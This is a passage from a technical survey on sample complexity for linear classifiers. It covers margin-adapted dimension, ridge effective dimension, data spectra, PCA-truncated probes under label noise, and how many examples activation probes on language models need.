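The guarantee would fail for a rule that minimised ordinary training errors. *Structure discovery in PAC-learning by random projections* (Kabán and Reeve, 2024) considers points of the form e₁ + eᵢ with label +1 and −e₁ − eᵢ with label −1, where i is random and the e's are the unit vectors along the coordinate axes. A weight vector w with −1 on the first coordinate and 2 on every other coordinate that appears in the training sample labels the whole sample correctly and everything else wrongly. With 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, its test error is at least 90%. The spectrum has one eigenvalue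 close to 1 and 9,999 that add up to about 1, so k_γ is only 4 at γ = 0.5. Scaled to length 1, this w has outputs of about 0.016 on the sample, so a rule that requires outputs above 0.5 rejects it. Any unit-length w that meets this requirement on a typical sample must have a weight of at least 0.47 on the first coordinate, which leaves enough length to misclassify at most three of the 9,999 values of i.

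### Why fewer examples are not enough

Sabato and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for individual distributions, not just the worst one. The proof first shows that shattering can cause learning to fail.

If linear functions can shatter 2n random points with margin γ, then some w labels the first n correctly and the other n wrongly, all with margin γ. The classifier −w does the reverse. Since w and −w disagree everywhere, at least one has a test error of 50% or more, yet each has no margin errors on one half of the points. So for at least one half, a margin-error minimiser could return a classifier no better than guessing. The halves are interchangeable, so if 2n random points can be shattered at this margin with probability p, this failure is possible on a sample of n points with probability at least p/2.

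The second step is to determine when m points can be shattered with margin γ. This requires the condition yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≤ 1/γ², used earlier to describe how well the tail can fit random labels, to hold for every labelling y. It does if the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix XXᵀ is at least mγ², because y has squared length m and the left-hand side is therefore at most m divided by that eigenvalue. Shattering without a margin requires only that the points be linearly independent, which means that the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, whereas shattering with a margin requires it to be sufficiently far above zero.

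According to random matrix theory, this eigenvalue is about σ²(√d − √m)² for large d and m if all d coordinates are independent with variance σ². Setting this equal to mγ² gives m = d/(1 + γ/σ)², while k_γ is about d/(1 + γ²/σ²). This m is always between k_γ/2 and k_γ. For 10,000 coordinates with σ = γ = 0.01, m is 2,500 and k_γ is 5,000, so margin-error minimisation can fail with 1,250 examples.

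To extend this to unequal variances, Sabato and colleagues prove a new bound on the smallest eigenvalue and consider two cases. If the k_γ-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at least γ², the data have k_γ directions with enough variance to shatter a number of points proportional to k_γ. If it is smaller, the directions from the k_γ-th onwards each have variance below γ², but their total variance exceeds γ²(k_γ − 1), because k_γ would otherwise be smaller. That is enough to shatter a similar number of points. In both cases, margin-error minimisation needs at least βk_γ − C examples, for constants β and C that do not depend on the dimension or the variances.

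The lower bound holds for any labelling rule. For the distributions it covers, the number of examples needed changes by no more than the gap between the upper and lower bounds, whether the best separator points along a direction of high or low variance.

### What the lower bound assumes

The lower bound covers distributions whose coordinates are independent after a suitable rotation. Each coordinate must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian whose variance is a fixed multiple of the coordinate's variance. Gaussians and uniform distributions on boxes meet both conditions. Some restriction on the tails is unavoidable, because mixing in an enormous vector with a tiny probability would make the covariance arbitrarily large while hardly changing the difficulty of learning. Pixels of real images depend on one another in ways that no rotation removes, so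 only the upper bound has been proven for them.

The bounds also differ by 1/ε² and logarithmic factors. The lower bound gives the number of examples needed to do clearly better than guessing, but not the number needed to reduce the error from 2% to 1%. Sabato and colleagues note that for very small errors, other properties of the distribution can determine how many examples are needed.

A further limit is the requirement that every margin-error minimiser succeed, because other learning rules can do much better on the same data. Consider two classes that are spherical Gaussians with variance 1 in each of d directions, with centres at distance v on either side of the origin. At γ = v/2, k_γ is about d/(1 + v²/4). For d = 10,000 and v = 5 this is 1,380, and the eigenvalue calculation implies that in about half of all samples of 400 examples, some minimiser is no better than guessing. The simple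 rule w = Σ yᵢxᵢ has an error of about 1.3% after only 100 examples. It needs of the order of d/v⁴ examples rather than d/v², because it averages out the noise in the class centres instead of searching for weights that exploit it.

Limiting the sum of the absolute weights can also require fewer examples than limiting the length of w. Suppose the label equals one of d = 10,000 independent coordinates, each +1 or −1. Then k₁ = 5,000, and a rule that limits the length of w needs a number of examples proportional to d. According to earlier work that Sabato and colleagues cite, limiting the sum of the absolute weights reduces this to the order of ln d.

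### Two distributions with the same covariance

Sabato and colleagues use a pair of examples to show that no formula computed from the covariance matrix can settle the question for all distributions. In both examples, the label is always the first coordinate, which is +1 or −1.

In the first distribution, the other d − 1 coordinates are independently +1/√2 or −1/√2. In the second, they are all zero with probability ½, and otherwise each is independently +1 or −1. Both covariance matrices are diagonal, with 1 as the first diagonal entry and ½ as the others. So k₁ is about d/3 for both, or 3,334 in 10,000 dimensions.

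The first distribution has independent coordinates, so the lower bound applies and the number of examples must grow in proportion to d. On the second, ten examples suffice with probability 99.9%. Each example has probability one half of being zero in every coordinate except the first. Once the sample contains such a point, the only w of length at most 1 that gives it an output of size 1 puts all its weight on the first coordinate, and that w classifies every point correctly.

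Both distributions have sub-Gaussian tails, so the difference comes from the dependence between coordinates. In the second distribution the noise coordinates switch on and off together, which leaves some examples free of noise. The covariance matrix contains only the average products of pairs of coordinates, so it would be the same if weaker noise were present in every example.

### The effective dimension of ridge regression

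Statisticians arrived at almost the same measure from a different problem. Ridge regression chooses w to minimise the average squared error on the sample plus a penalty μ|w|². Along a principal direction with variance λᵢ, the penalty shrinks the fitted weight by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) compared with ordinary least squares. The factor is close to 1 where the variance is much larger than μ and close to 0 where it is much smaller. The effective dimension is the sum of these factors,

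d_eff(μ) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ).

The effective dimension d_eff measures how much label noise gets into the predictions. If each label contains independent noise of variance s², the noise adds (s²/n)·Σ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ))² to the mean squared error at the training points, where the λᵢ are computed from the sample. This is at most s²·d_eff/n, whereas least squares on k independent coordinates would add s²k/n.

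Setting μ = γ² connects the two measures. Each term λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ²) is at most min(1, λᵢ/γ²) and at least half of it. In the sum of min(1, λᵢ/γ²), each direction with variance above γ² adds 1 and every other direction adds its variance divided by γ², so the sum equals the smallest value of k + η_k/γ². Therefore d_eff(γ²) is at most 2k_γ, and k_γ is at most 2·d_eff(γ²) + 1.

For the spectrum 1/i² and γ = 0.1, the effective dimension is 15.2, compared with k_γ = 10. For the example with 1,001 coordinates and γ = 1, it is 2.0, compared with 1. For the images, it is about 18 at γ = 0.1 and 119 at γ = 0.01. The choice μ = γ² is natural because a w that separates the classes at margin γ with outputs of size 1 has length 1/γ, so its penalty is 1, the same as the squared error of predicting zero everywhere. However, the effective dimension describes squared error, which can be a poor guide to classification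 error, as it was for least squares on evenly spread data.

### Eigenvalues of the sample

Both measures use the eigenvalues of the distribution, which researchers usually don't know. In 1999 Schölkopf, Shawe-Taylor, Smola and Williamson published generalisation bounds that use the eigenvalues of the sample's Gram matrix instead. However, Sabato and colleagues point out that the two sets of eigenvalues can be quite different in small samples.

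With 1,000 examples, k_γ computed from the sample eigenvalues can never exceed 1,000. If the points have length 1 and spread evenly over 10,000 directions, the true value at γ = 0.01 is 5,000, so the sample estimate is at least five times too small. A theorem stated in terms of sample eigenvalues has to account for this error. It is not valid to take a theorem about the distribution's eigenvalues and simply substitute the sample eigenvalues.

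Estimating the true spectrum takes more points but no more labels. This suits active learning, in which unlabelled examples are plentiful and the learner chooses which to have labelled. Sabato and colleagues suggest estimating k_γ from the unlabelled examples and using it to decide which labels are still worth obtaining. The learning algorithm doesn't need the estimate, because the upper bound holds for any margin-error minimiser.

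### A margin bound that contains d

Jin and Wang, in *Dimensionality Dependent PAC-Bayes Margin Bound*, combine margin and dimension without using the spectrum. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a classifier drawn at random. Here its weights come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, centred at a·w, where w has length 1 and a is a positive number. If the point x has margin γ relative to its length, the random classifier mislabels it with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds aγ. Increasing a therefore reduces the training error, but it also moves the Gaussian further from the distribution fixed in advance, and the bound increases with that distance.

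In the earlier version of the bound the charge is a²/2. Jin and Wang replace it with

(d/2)·ln(1 + a²/d).

This is the divergence from a Gaussian centred at zero whose variance is 1 + a²/d in every direction instead of 1. The divergence is always smaller than a²/2 and approaches it as d grows. For fixed d, it grows only like the logarithm of a, so the researcher can use a much larger a. The bound therefore also nearly recovers the VC bound when few points lie extremely close to the hyperplane.

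Suppose 1,000 training points all have a margin of 0.1. With 95% confidence and the best choice of a, the earlier bound limits the test error of w to about 50%. The new term hardly changes this limit in 10,000 dimensions but lowers it to about 10% in 20 dimensions. Both figures include a factor of 2 for passing from the random classifier to w itself. By the projection argument, the 10% limit also holds for data exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace of a larger space. Faint noise in every coordinate barely changes k_γ, but it raises the dimension in the formula back to 10,000 and so removes the improvement.

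Jin and Wang tested the bound on 12 public data sets with support vector machines, which are maximum-margin classifiers that tolerate some errors, using polynomial kernels of varying degree. On the eight sets with more than 2,000 examples, the bound was clearly tighter than both the earlier margin bound and the VC bound. On all but one of these, it also rose and fell with the test error as the degree changed, so it could help in choosing the degree. On the four sets with fewer than 1,000 examples, none of the three bounds was useful in practice.

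### Letting a random projection find the structure

Another approach uses random projection to q dimensions, as the proofs of the large-margin bounds did. Kabán and Durrant (2020), in *Structure from Randomness in Halfspace Learning with the Zero-One Loss*, calculate the probability f_q(θ) that a Gaussian projection moves a point to the other side of the hyperplane, where θ is the angle between w and yx. For a correctly labelled point it is at most exp(−q·cos²θ/2), whatever the value of d. They prove that, for a q chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ every w has a test error of at most

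(average of min(1, 2f_q(θᵢ)) over the sample) + 1.6·√(q/n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The projection is used only in the proof, and the classifier uses all the coordinates. The first term acts as a loss that falls smoothly as a point gets further from the hyperplane, much like the ramp loss. But its shape follows from the projection and does not change when the data or the weights are rescaled. The proof shows that the loss has a slope of order √q as a function of cos θ and then applies the contraction lemma.

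With a margin of 0.1 on 100,000 examples and q = 500, the three terms add up to about 15%, twice the 7.6% from the ramp loss. The new bound can be tighter when margins vary, since points far from the hyperplane contribute almost nothing. But it depends only on the angles between w and the points. If the data lie in 20 dimensions and the margin is 0.001, f_q is close to one half for any q that the sample size allows, and the bound is useless even though the dimension bound guarantees 2%.

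Kabán and Reeve remove this weakness by letting the classifier adapt to the projected data. They measure how much the loss changes when the best q-dimensional classifier replaces the original w, and call this the compressive distortion of w. If the data lie in a 20-dimensional subspace and q is at least 20, the projection almost surely loses no information about them, so the distortion is zero at any margin. If a fraction θ of the points lies outside the subspace, the distortion is at most θ. For a class of linear classifiers with distortion at most θ, in a sense that covers all of them at once, minimising the training error gives an excess test error of order

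θ + √(q/n).

The paper also proves that, for q ≤ n ≤ d, every learning method has an expected excess error of at least (θ + √(q/n))/32 on some distribution that satisfies the same condition, so the rate cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

This notion of closeness to a subspace allows a few points to be anywhere but requires the rest to lie exactly in the subspace. Sensor noise moves every image out of it, which makes θ equal to 1. For that case Kabán and Reeve bound the distortion by the length of w times a quantity that depends on the eigenvalues beyond roughly the first q. For the images with 1% of their squared length in the tail, with q = 40 and a loss of slope 1, the bound is 0.088·|w|. If w has length 10, which corresponds to outputs of size 1 at margin 0.1, the bound is 0.88 and guarantees almost nothing. It falls as q grows, but for fixed q more examples do not reduce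 it, whereas the tail term in the bound of Sabato and colleagues shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithm.

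## Do real data have this structure, and do classifiers gain from it?

Low dimension explains why linear classifiers succeed on real data only if the variance of the data is concentrated in a few directions and the classifiers owe some of their accuracy to that concentration. Researchers can check the first condition by computing the spectrum of the data's covariance matrix. To check the second, they must change the spectrum, or the directions a classifier may use, and compare the errors. High accuracy after training on few examples is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because a large margin can also produce that accuracy.

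### Manifold dimension of images

Many published figures for the dimension of real data are estimates of manifold dimension, which can be low for a curved set that hyperplanes can label in any way at all. A widely used set of figures for images comes from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their method uses distances between neighbours. Where points spread evenly over m dimensions, the number of points within distance r of a given point x grows like rᵐ. The higher m is, the more nearly equal are the distances from x to its nearest neighbours. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate of m at x from s neighbours is

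(s − 1) / [ ln(T_s/T_1) + ln(T_s/T_2) + … + ln(T_s/T_{s−1}) ].

Averaging the inverses of the estimates at individual points, then inverting the result, gives an estimate for the whole data set. Using 3 to 20 neighbours per point, Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 13 to 26 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose images have 150,528 coordinates, they estimated 26 to 43.

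These estimates depend heavily on the method. On CIFAR-10 this estimator gave 21 with five neighbours, while three others gave 7, 11 and 96. It also greatly underestimates high dimensions. After Pope and colleagues added noise spread over 2,560 dimensions to the CIFAR-10 images, it gave between 136 and 197.

They then tested whether a low dimension makes learning easier, using a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. Holding all but 16 of the numbers fixed gives images with a manifold dimension of at most 16, and varying more of them raises the limit. They trained ResNet-18 to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles with limits of 16, 32, 64 and 128, and it needed more examples to reach the same test error when the limit was higher. When they kept the limit at 128 and varied the image size from 768 to 196,608 coordinates, the number of examples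 needed hardly changed. With real images, in pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house numbers, higher estimated dimension roughly went with higher test error, but the curves of error against sample size crossed at small sample sizes.

The experiment with generated dogs tests the effect of dimension well, since it varies the dimension and holds the rest nearly constant, but the dimension is that of a manifold rather than a subspace, and the classifier is a deep network. For a linear classifier, part of the result follows from algebra. The largest images were made by copying the pixels of smaller ones, and the weights on the copies of a pixel add up, so a hyperplane can produce the same labellings before and after the enlargement. Whether linear classifiers need more examples as the manifold dimension rises depends on how much the manifold curves, which Pope and colleagues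 did not measure.

### Spectra of images

For linear classifiers, the relevant measurement is the spectrum of the data's uncentred covariance matrix. In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found that the eigenvalues for typical classification data sets drop sharply at first, and then a large number of small ones spread evenly over an exponentially large range. They call such a spectrum "sloppy".

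After the initial drop, this spectrum has no natural cutoff, so it does not determine a dimension such as k = 20. The margin-adapted dimension k_γ is still well defined. Suppose the 3,072 eigenvalues of a CIFAR-10-sized data set fell geometrically over six orders of magnitude, with no sharp initial drop, and the points had a mean squared length of 1. Then k_γ would be 73 at a margin of 0.1 and 619 at a margin of 0.01, while the smaller of d and 1/γ² would be 100 and 3,072 respectively. A sharp initial drop would lower k_γ further.

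A single summary number can hide the tail of a spectrum. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measures the spectra of network features by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals 20 if 20 directions share the variance equally. For eleven networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio in the final layer was between 1.9 and 4.2. This does not mean that a classifier can use only 2 to 4 directions, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the ratio. For the spectrum 1/i², the ratio is only 2.5, while k_γ at a margin of 0.1 is 10. Yadav's networks with higher ratios were more accurate, so a lower ratio is not always better. In another experiment, projecting the features of three networks onto the directions that hold 95% of the variance lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points on average.

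### A bound computed from the spectrum

Yang and colleagues also turned the shape of the spectrum into a generalisation bound, using the PAC-Bayes technique. If P is a distribution over weights fixed before training and Q one chosen afterwards, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average test error under Q is at most

(average training error under Q) + √( (KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ),

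where KL(Q, P) is the divergence between the two distributions. Take P to be a Gaussian with variance 1/ε in every direction, and centre Q at the trained weights. In a direction where the training loss hardly changes, Q can be as wide as P without raising the training error, and the direction then adds to the divergence only through the distance between the two centres. Where the loss is steep, Q must be narrow, and the divergence grows by about half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances. The bound therefore depends on how many directions are steep.

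The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure this steepness. Yang and colleagues define the effective dimension as the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are at least ε/(2(n − 1)). *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes it as the number of combinations of weights that the training data strongly constrain, and notes that the bound is small if the eigenvalues below this threshold decay quickly.

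For a linear classifier trained with the loss ½(w·x − y)², the Hessian is the uncentred covariance matrix of the sample, so the eigenvalues of that matrix determine the effective dimension. In the running example, the 20 leading eigenvalues are about 0.05 and the rest are about 0.000001. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1, the threshold is 0.0005, so the effective dimension is 20.

The link between the data's structure and generalisation is looser in deep networks. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at most the sum of the data's eigenvalues times a factor that depends on the size of the weights. In a network with about 0.8 million parameters, they measured an effective dimension of about 2,500. For a two-layer network with 600 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST, their bound on the test error was 0.32. This is an improvement on VC-type bounds, which usually exceed 1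 for such networks, but it is still far above the typical test error of about 2%.

Yang and colleagues also trained deep networks on atypical data sets without the sloppy spectrum, and those networks generalised poorly. This supports a causal role for the spectrum in deep networks. For linear models, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues show in *Analytical characterization of sloppiness in neural networks* that the decay rate of the input eigenvalues helps determine the low-dimensional path that training follows.

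### Cutting the rank of image features

The most direct evidence about linear classifiers comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal features of a neural network whose weights are held fixed. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) classified CIFAR-10 photographs using the final features of three ImageNet-trained image networks as inputs. The probes were multi-class logistic regressions, with one weight vector for each of the ten classes, trained on 5,000 images.

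The first step was to compute the spectrum of the features and locate the class signal in it. Wang and Zhang define the signal along a principal component as the mean squared projection of the ten class averages onto that component.

| Network | Coordinates | Variance in first 60 components | Components holding 90% of variance | Class signal in first 40 components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
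| ResNet-18 | 512 | 70.8% | 205 | 98.9% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 73.2% | 191 | 98.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 58.6% | 443 | 98.7% |

No 20-dimensional subspace contains nearly all of the variance, since 27% to 41% of it lies beyond the first 60 principal components. But if the centred features are scaled to a mean squared length of 1, these figures imply that k_γ at a margin of 0.1 is between 27 and 60 for all three networks, well below the number of coordinates.

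The class signal is far more concentrated, with 9 to 11 components holding 90% of it. This is partly automatic, because the features are centred and ten class averages therefore span at most nine dimensions. However, these nine dimensions also lie almost entirely among the leading components, which was not guaranteed because PCA doesn't use labels.

Wang and Zhang then replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with random wrong classes. For a range of values of k, they projected the features onto the first k principal components, trained a probe on the corrupted labels and measured its accuracy on 10,000 correctly labelled test images. They kept the software's default penalty on the weights. As a control, they repeated this with random perpendicular directions in place of the principal components. The table gives averages over three runs, in percentage points.

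| Network | Wrong labels | Accuracy with all coordinates | Best accuracy with PCA | Usual best rank | Gain from PCA | Gain from random projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 73.6 | 79.0 | 60 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 64.0 | 76.7 | 40 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 70.6 | 76.6 | 100 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 60.4 | 73.2 | 60 | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 68.3 | 86.1 | 60 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
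| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 49.0 | 85.0 | 60 | 36.0 | 27.0 |

With 40% wrong labels, cutting EfficientNet-B0's features from 1,280 coordinates to about 60 raised accuracy by 36.0 points. This brought it to within 3.8 points of the 88.8% that the same features reach with clean labels. For ResNet-18, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 21.7 points to 4.1. EfficientNet-B0 probably gains most because it has only about four examples per coordinate, while the other two networks have about ten.

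With clean labels, full rank or close to it was best for all three networks, and no cut in rank improved accuracy by more than about 0.1 points. The low-variance directions therefore did harm only when there were wrong labels to fit. This confirms one implication of the argument from dimension, that low-variance directions give a classifier room to fit labels unrelated to the data.

The random projections recovered roughly 40% to 75% of the gain from PCA. A random subspace is unrelated to the spectrum, so this share must come from having fewer weights to fit the wrong labels with. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma would also suggest this. The rest of the gain depends on PCA ordering the components by variance, which keeps the class signal intact while removing the low-variance tail.

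The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-100. Full rank was best with 20% wrong labels, while cutting the rank gained 1.7 points at 40%, 4.3 at 60% and 4.6 at 80%. The averages of the 100 classes can span 99 dimensions, so keeping only 60 components probably discards signal along with noise. In a single run where Wang and Zhang fine-tuned ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-100 labels instead of freezing it, high or full rank was best.

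None of these probes had more coordinates than examples, since even EfficientNet-B0 has only 1,280 coordinates and there were 5,000 examples. The experiments show overfitting in the tail of a spectrum, but in an easier regime than the 1,000 images with 10,000 coordinates.

### Why a tuned probe on all coordinates did better

The default penalty was a poor baseline. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the rank and the strength of the penalty, and trained on the other 4,000. A probe on all coordinates with a tuned penalty beat the tuned PCA probe in all six noisy settings, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. For EfficientNet-B0 at 40% wrong labels, the probe on all coordinates reached 50.2% accuracy with the default penalty and 85.9% with a tuned one, while the PCA probe reached 84.1% and 85.3%.

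The likely reason is that a penalty on |w|² already suppresses low-variance directions, as PCA does, but more gradually. The shrinkage factors of ridge regression, λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ), fall smoothly as the variance drops, whereas PCA uses factors of 1 up to the chosen rank and 0 after it. A cutoff at rank 60 keeps the sixtieth component and discards the sixty-first, which makes little sense if their variances are nearly equal, as is normal for a spectrum without a sharp drop. Ridge regression can still use the 1% to 1.5% of the class signal beyond the first 40 components, as well as any useful differences that the class averages do not capture.

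Logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way, with a variance threshold of order 1/(Cn), where C is the setting that Wang and Zhang tuned. At the default C = 1 and n = 4,000, the threshold is about 0.00025, so the penalty barely affects most directions. At C = 0.001, the lowest value they tried, the threshold is about 0.25.

This result supports the argument from dimension, even though PCA did worse in the comparison. The theory requires a limit on the size of w, not a search for the subspace. Once the limit is tight enough, a classifier on all the coordinates has about as little capacity to fit noise as one restricted to the leading directions. Wang and Zhang accordingly offer the rank sweep for diagnosing overfitting and recommend ordinary tuning of the penalty as a method.

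### How many components to keep

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate when dropping components should help. Their model learner runs PCA on n_u unlabelled points, keeps the first m components, and then fits a linear regression on n_l separate labelled points. The data are Gaussian in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, where the variance is λ. The labels are real numbers, generated by a true weight vector w* with added noise of variance σ². They derive the exact error when n_u, n_l, m and d grow in proportion, and their simulations with d = 500 match it closely.

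The error in estimating w* has three parts:

- The *missing signal* is the part of w* that the regression cannot recover. Some of it lies in the discarded directions, and when m exceeds n_l some of it lies in retained directions that the labelled examples do not determine.
- The *leaked signal* arises because PCA finds the spike only approximately, so part of it falls outside the retained components. The discarded coordinates are then correlated with the retained ones, and the regression wrongly credits the retained ones with their effect.
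- The *variance* comes from fitting noise. Its size is the label noise, plus the unpredictable effect of the discarded coordinates, multiplied by m/(n_l − m) if m is below n_l and by n_l/(m − n_l) if m is above it.

With 1,000 labelled examples, the multiplier in the variance is 0.02 for 20 components, 1 for 500 and 9 for 900. It falls to 0.11 for 10,000 components, but the regression then recovers only a tenth of the signal in any direction other than the spike.

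The best m depends on how much labelled and unlabelled data is available. When both are scarce, keeping nearly all the components works best, because PCA cannot identify the ones that matter. The leading sample component carries no information about the spike unless the number of unlabelled points, n_u, exceeds d/(λ − 1)². With d = 500 and λ = 2, this takes more than 500 points. With λ = 5, it takes only 32, and with 311 points the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is 0.64.

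When unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are few, it is best to keep few components, sometimes only one. Njaradi and colleagues consider this mix of data typical of modern machine learning, where networks train on huge unlabelled datasets before being fitted to a small labelled one.

When labels are plentiful, there is little reason to discard anything. If the unlabelled data are unlimited, dropping the last few components raises the error once the number of labelled examples exceeds

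d · ( 1 + 1/(S(1 − a)) ),

where S = |w*|²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio and a is the share of |w*|² that lies along the spike. With d = 500 and a = 0.75, the threshold is 722 examples for S = 9 and 2,500 for S = 1, so noisier labels favour keeping fewer components for longer. If a = 1, the threshold is infinite, because every other direction contains only noise.

Njaradi and colleagues extend the calculation to ridge regression, and their result supports the explanation for why the tuned probe won. As the ridge penalty grows, the range of sample sizes for which cutting components helps shrinks. Keeping every component is best on either side of this range, and with a large enough penalty the range disappears.

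The theory is about regression, and its squared errors don't necessarily track classification errors, so the formulas predict a pattern for classification but not error rates.

### Tests on language models

Njaradi and colleagues looked for the pattern in real features using Pythia, a family of language models with publicly released copies saved throughout training. They took the final-layer activations of each text's last token, which have 512 coordinates in the 70-million-parameter model and 1,024 in the 410-million-parameter one. Their main task was SST-2, in which a probe labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the number of training steps as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data. For each saved copy of the smaller model, they ran PCA on its activations for up to 102,400 passages from its training text. They then trained probes on 100 to 67,349 labelled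 sentences, using 2 to 512 of the principal components.

The results broadly followed the theory. With 2,000 labelled sentences, an intermediate number of components gave the best accuracy, and models trained for longer did best with fewer components. With all 67,349 sentences, accuracy kept rising as components were added. With only about 100 sentences, the best number was high again, though it varied a lot between runs. These smallest samples most closely match the problem of having more dimensions than examples, but the evidence from them is the least stable.

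Njaradi and colleagues also report that tuned PCA always matched or beat the use of all features. It could not have done worse, because they chose the number of components by accuracy on the same 872 sentences on which they report accuracy, and the choices included all 512. Their probes also had a fixed, very small penalty on the weights, so tuning the penalty might have removed the advantage, as it did for Wang and Zhang.

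The label-noise experiment is a stronger test because it changes one factor and checks a prediction made in advance. Njaradi and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random ones in nine tasks, eight of them classification, from GLUE, a language benchmark that includes SST-2. With PCA computed on the labelled task's own texts, the average best number of components fell from 185 to 99 for the smaller model and from 321 to 147 for the larger one. The main exception was WNLI, where the best number rose from 8 to 35 in the smaller model. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this reversal to instability, because WNLI has only 634 training examples and sentences from its training set often reappear in its validation set with the opposite label.

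The best number of directions also varied widely between tasks, which averages obscure. For the smaller model with clean labels, it was 364 for MNLI, the largest task, and 17 for CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Both tasks used the same kind of activations from the same model, and the spectrum followed an approximate power law, in which no dimension stands out. The best number of directions therefore depends on the task and the number of labels as well as on the data.

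### How many labelled examples a probe needs

Probes on larger language models often work with far fewer examples than coordinates. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) cites other work from that year in which a few hundred examples were enough. Activations of current models have thousands of coordinates, so a guarantee based on d alone gives no useful error bound for such probes.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured learning curves for probes on three monitoring tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting replies that could harm a person, and checking whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each probe applied a linear rule to every token and took a weighted average over the conversation, so it was nearly but not exactly a linear classifier. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and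 the probes took activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT as input.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.024 for high-stakes situations and by 0.013 to 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following, it lowered the AUROC by 0.076 to 0.208. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of scores and calculated how many examples produce half of the total gain. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

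Success with 80 examples is consistent with the argument from dimension, but it is hard to explain by dimension alone. The leave-one-out bound k/(n + 1) guarantees an error below 10% from 80 examples only if the activations lie in at most eight dimensions, and nothing suggests that they do. A large margin, or a moderate margin with a falling spectrum, is a more plausible explanation, but Checkervarty did not measure margins.

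The three tasks differed in how well synthetic examples of one kind of conversation helped with other kinds. An example of an unjustified refusal does little to help a probe recognise a reply that contradicts a supplied document, although both count as failures to follow instructions. For high-stakes situations, examples of one kind covered the rest almost completely. Within one kind, all three tasks needed about the same number of examples, with medians of 7 to 11 for half the gain. A count of directions does not explain the differences between tasks either, because the directions that separate the classes within each kind were about equally spread out for all three, with an effective number between 3.4 and 4.0.

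Checkervarty also tested 118 properties of the activations, including the number of principal components needed to reach 95% of the possible gain, to see whether any would predict how many synthetic examples a probe needs. None was reliable across the 14 test sets. The best had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the number of examples needed, and with so many candidates, a match at least that good would arise by chance 44% of the time. Fourteen test sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the margin-adapted dimension is not among the listed candidates. Still, this is one of the few attempts to predict sample needs from the geometry of real activations.

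*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studied an even scarcer setting, with 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples, up to 1,750 for spam detection and 340 for detecting dishonest answers, raised the area under the same ranking curve by about 0.05 on average compared with balanced training. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit nearly vanished. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though the trend was not perfectly regular.

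Larger Qwen3 models have longer activation vectors, so if the number of coordinates determined how many examples a probe needs, probes on larger models would need more examples, not fewer. The result is consistent with ambient dimension mattering little. It does not test whether low intrinsic dimension is the reason, because a larger model may also separate spam from other messages by a wider margin, and Tyagi and Heimersheim did not vary intrinsic dimension and margin separately.

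## Why can a classifier that fits wrong labels exactly still predict well?

Wang and Zhang's probes lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy by fitting wrong labels under a weak penalty. Other models fit wrong labels perfectly and lose almost no accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) starts from an experiment in which deep networks matched every label in an image training set and still predicted reasonably well on new images, even when many of the labels were wrong. A rule that matches every training label exactly is said to interpolate. When an interpolating rule comes close to the best possible test error despite noisy labels, Bartlett and colleagues call the overfitting benign.

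Suppose a hyperplane in the 20 directions that matter separates two classes of images perfectly, and someone flips 100 of the 1,000 training labels at random. None of the bounds so far explains how a classifier could fit all 1,000 labels and still predict well.

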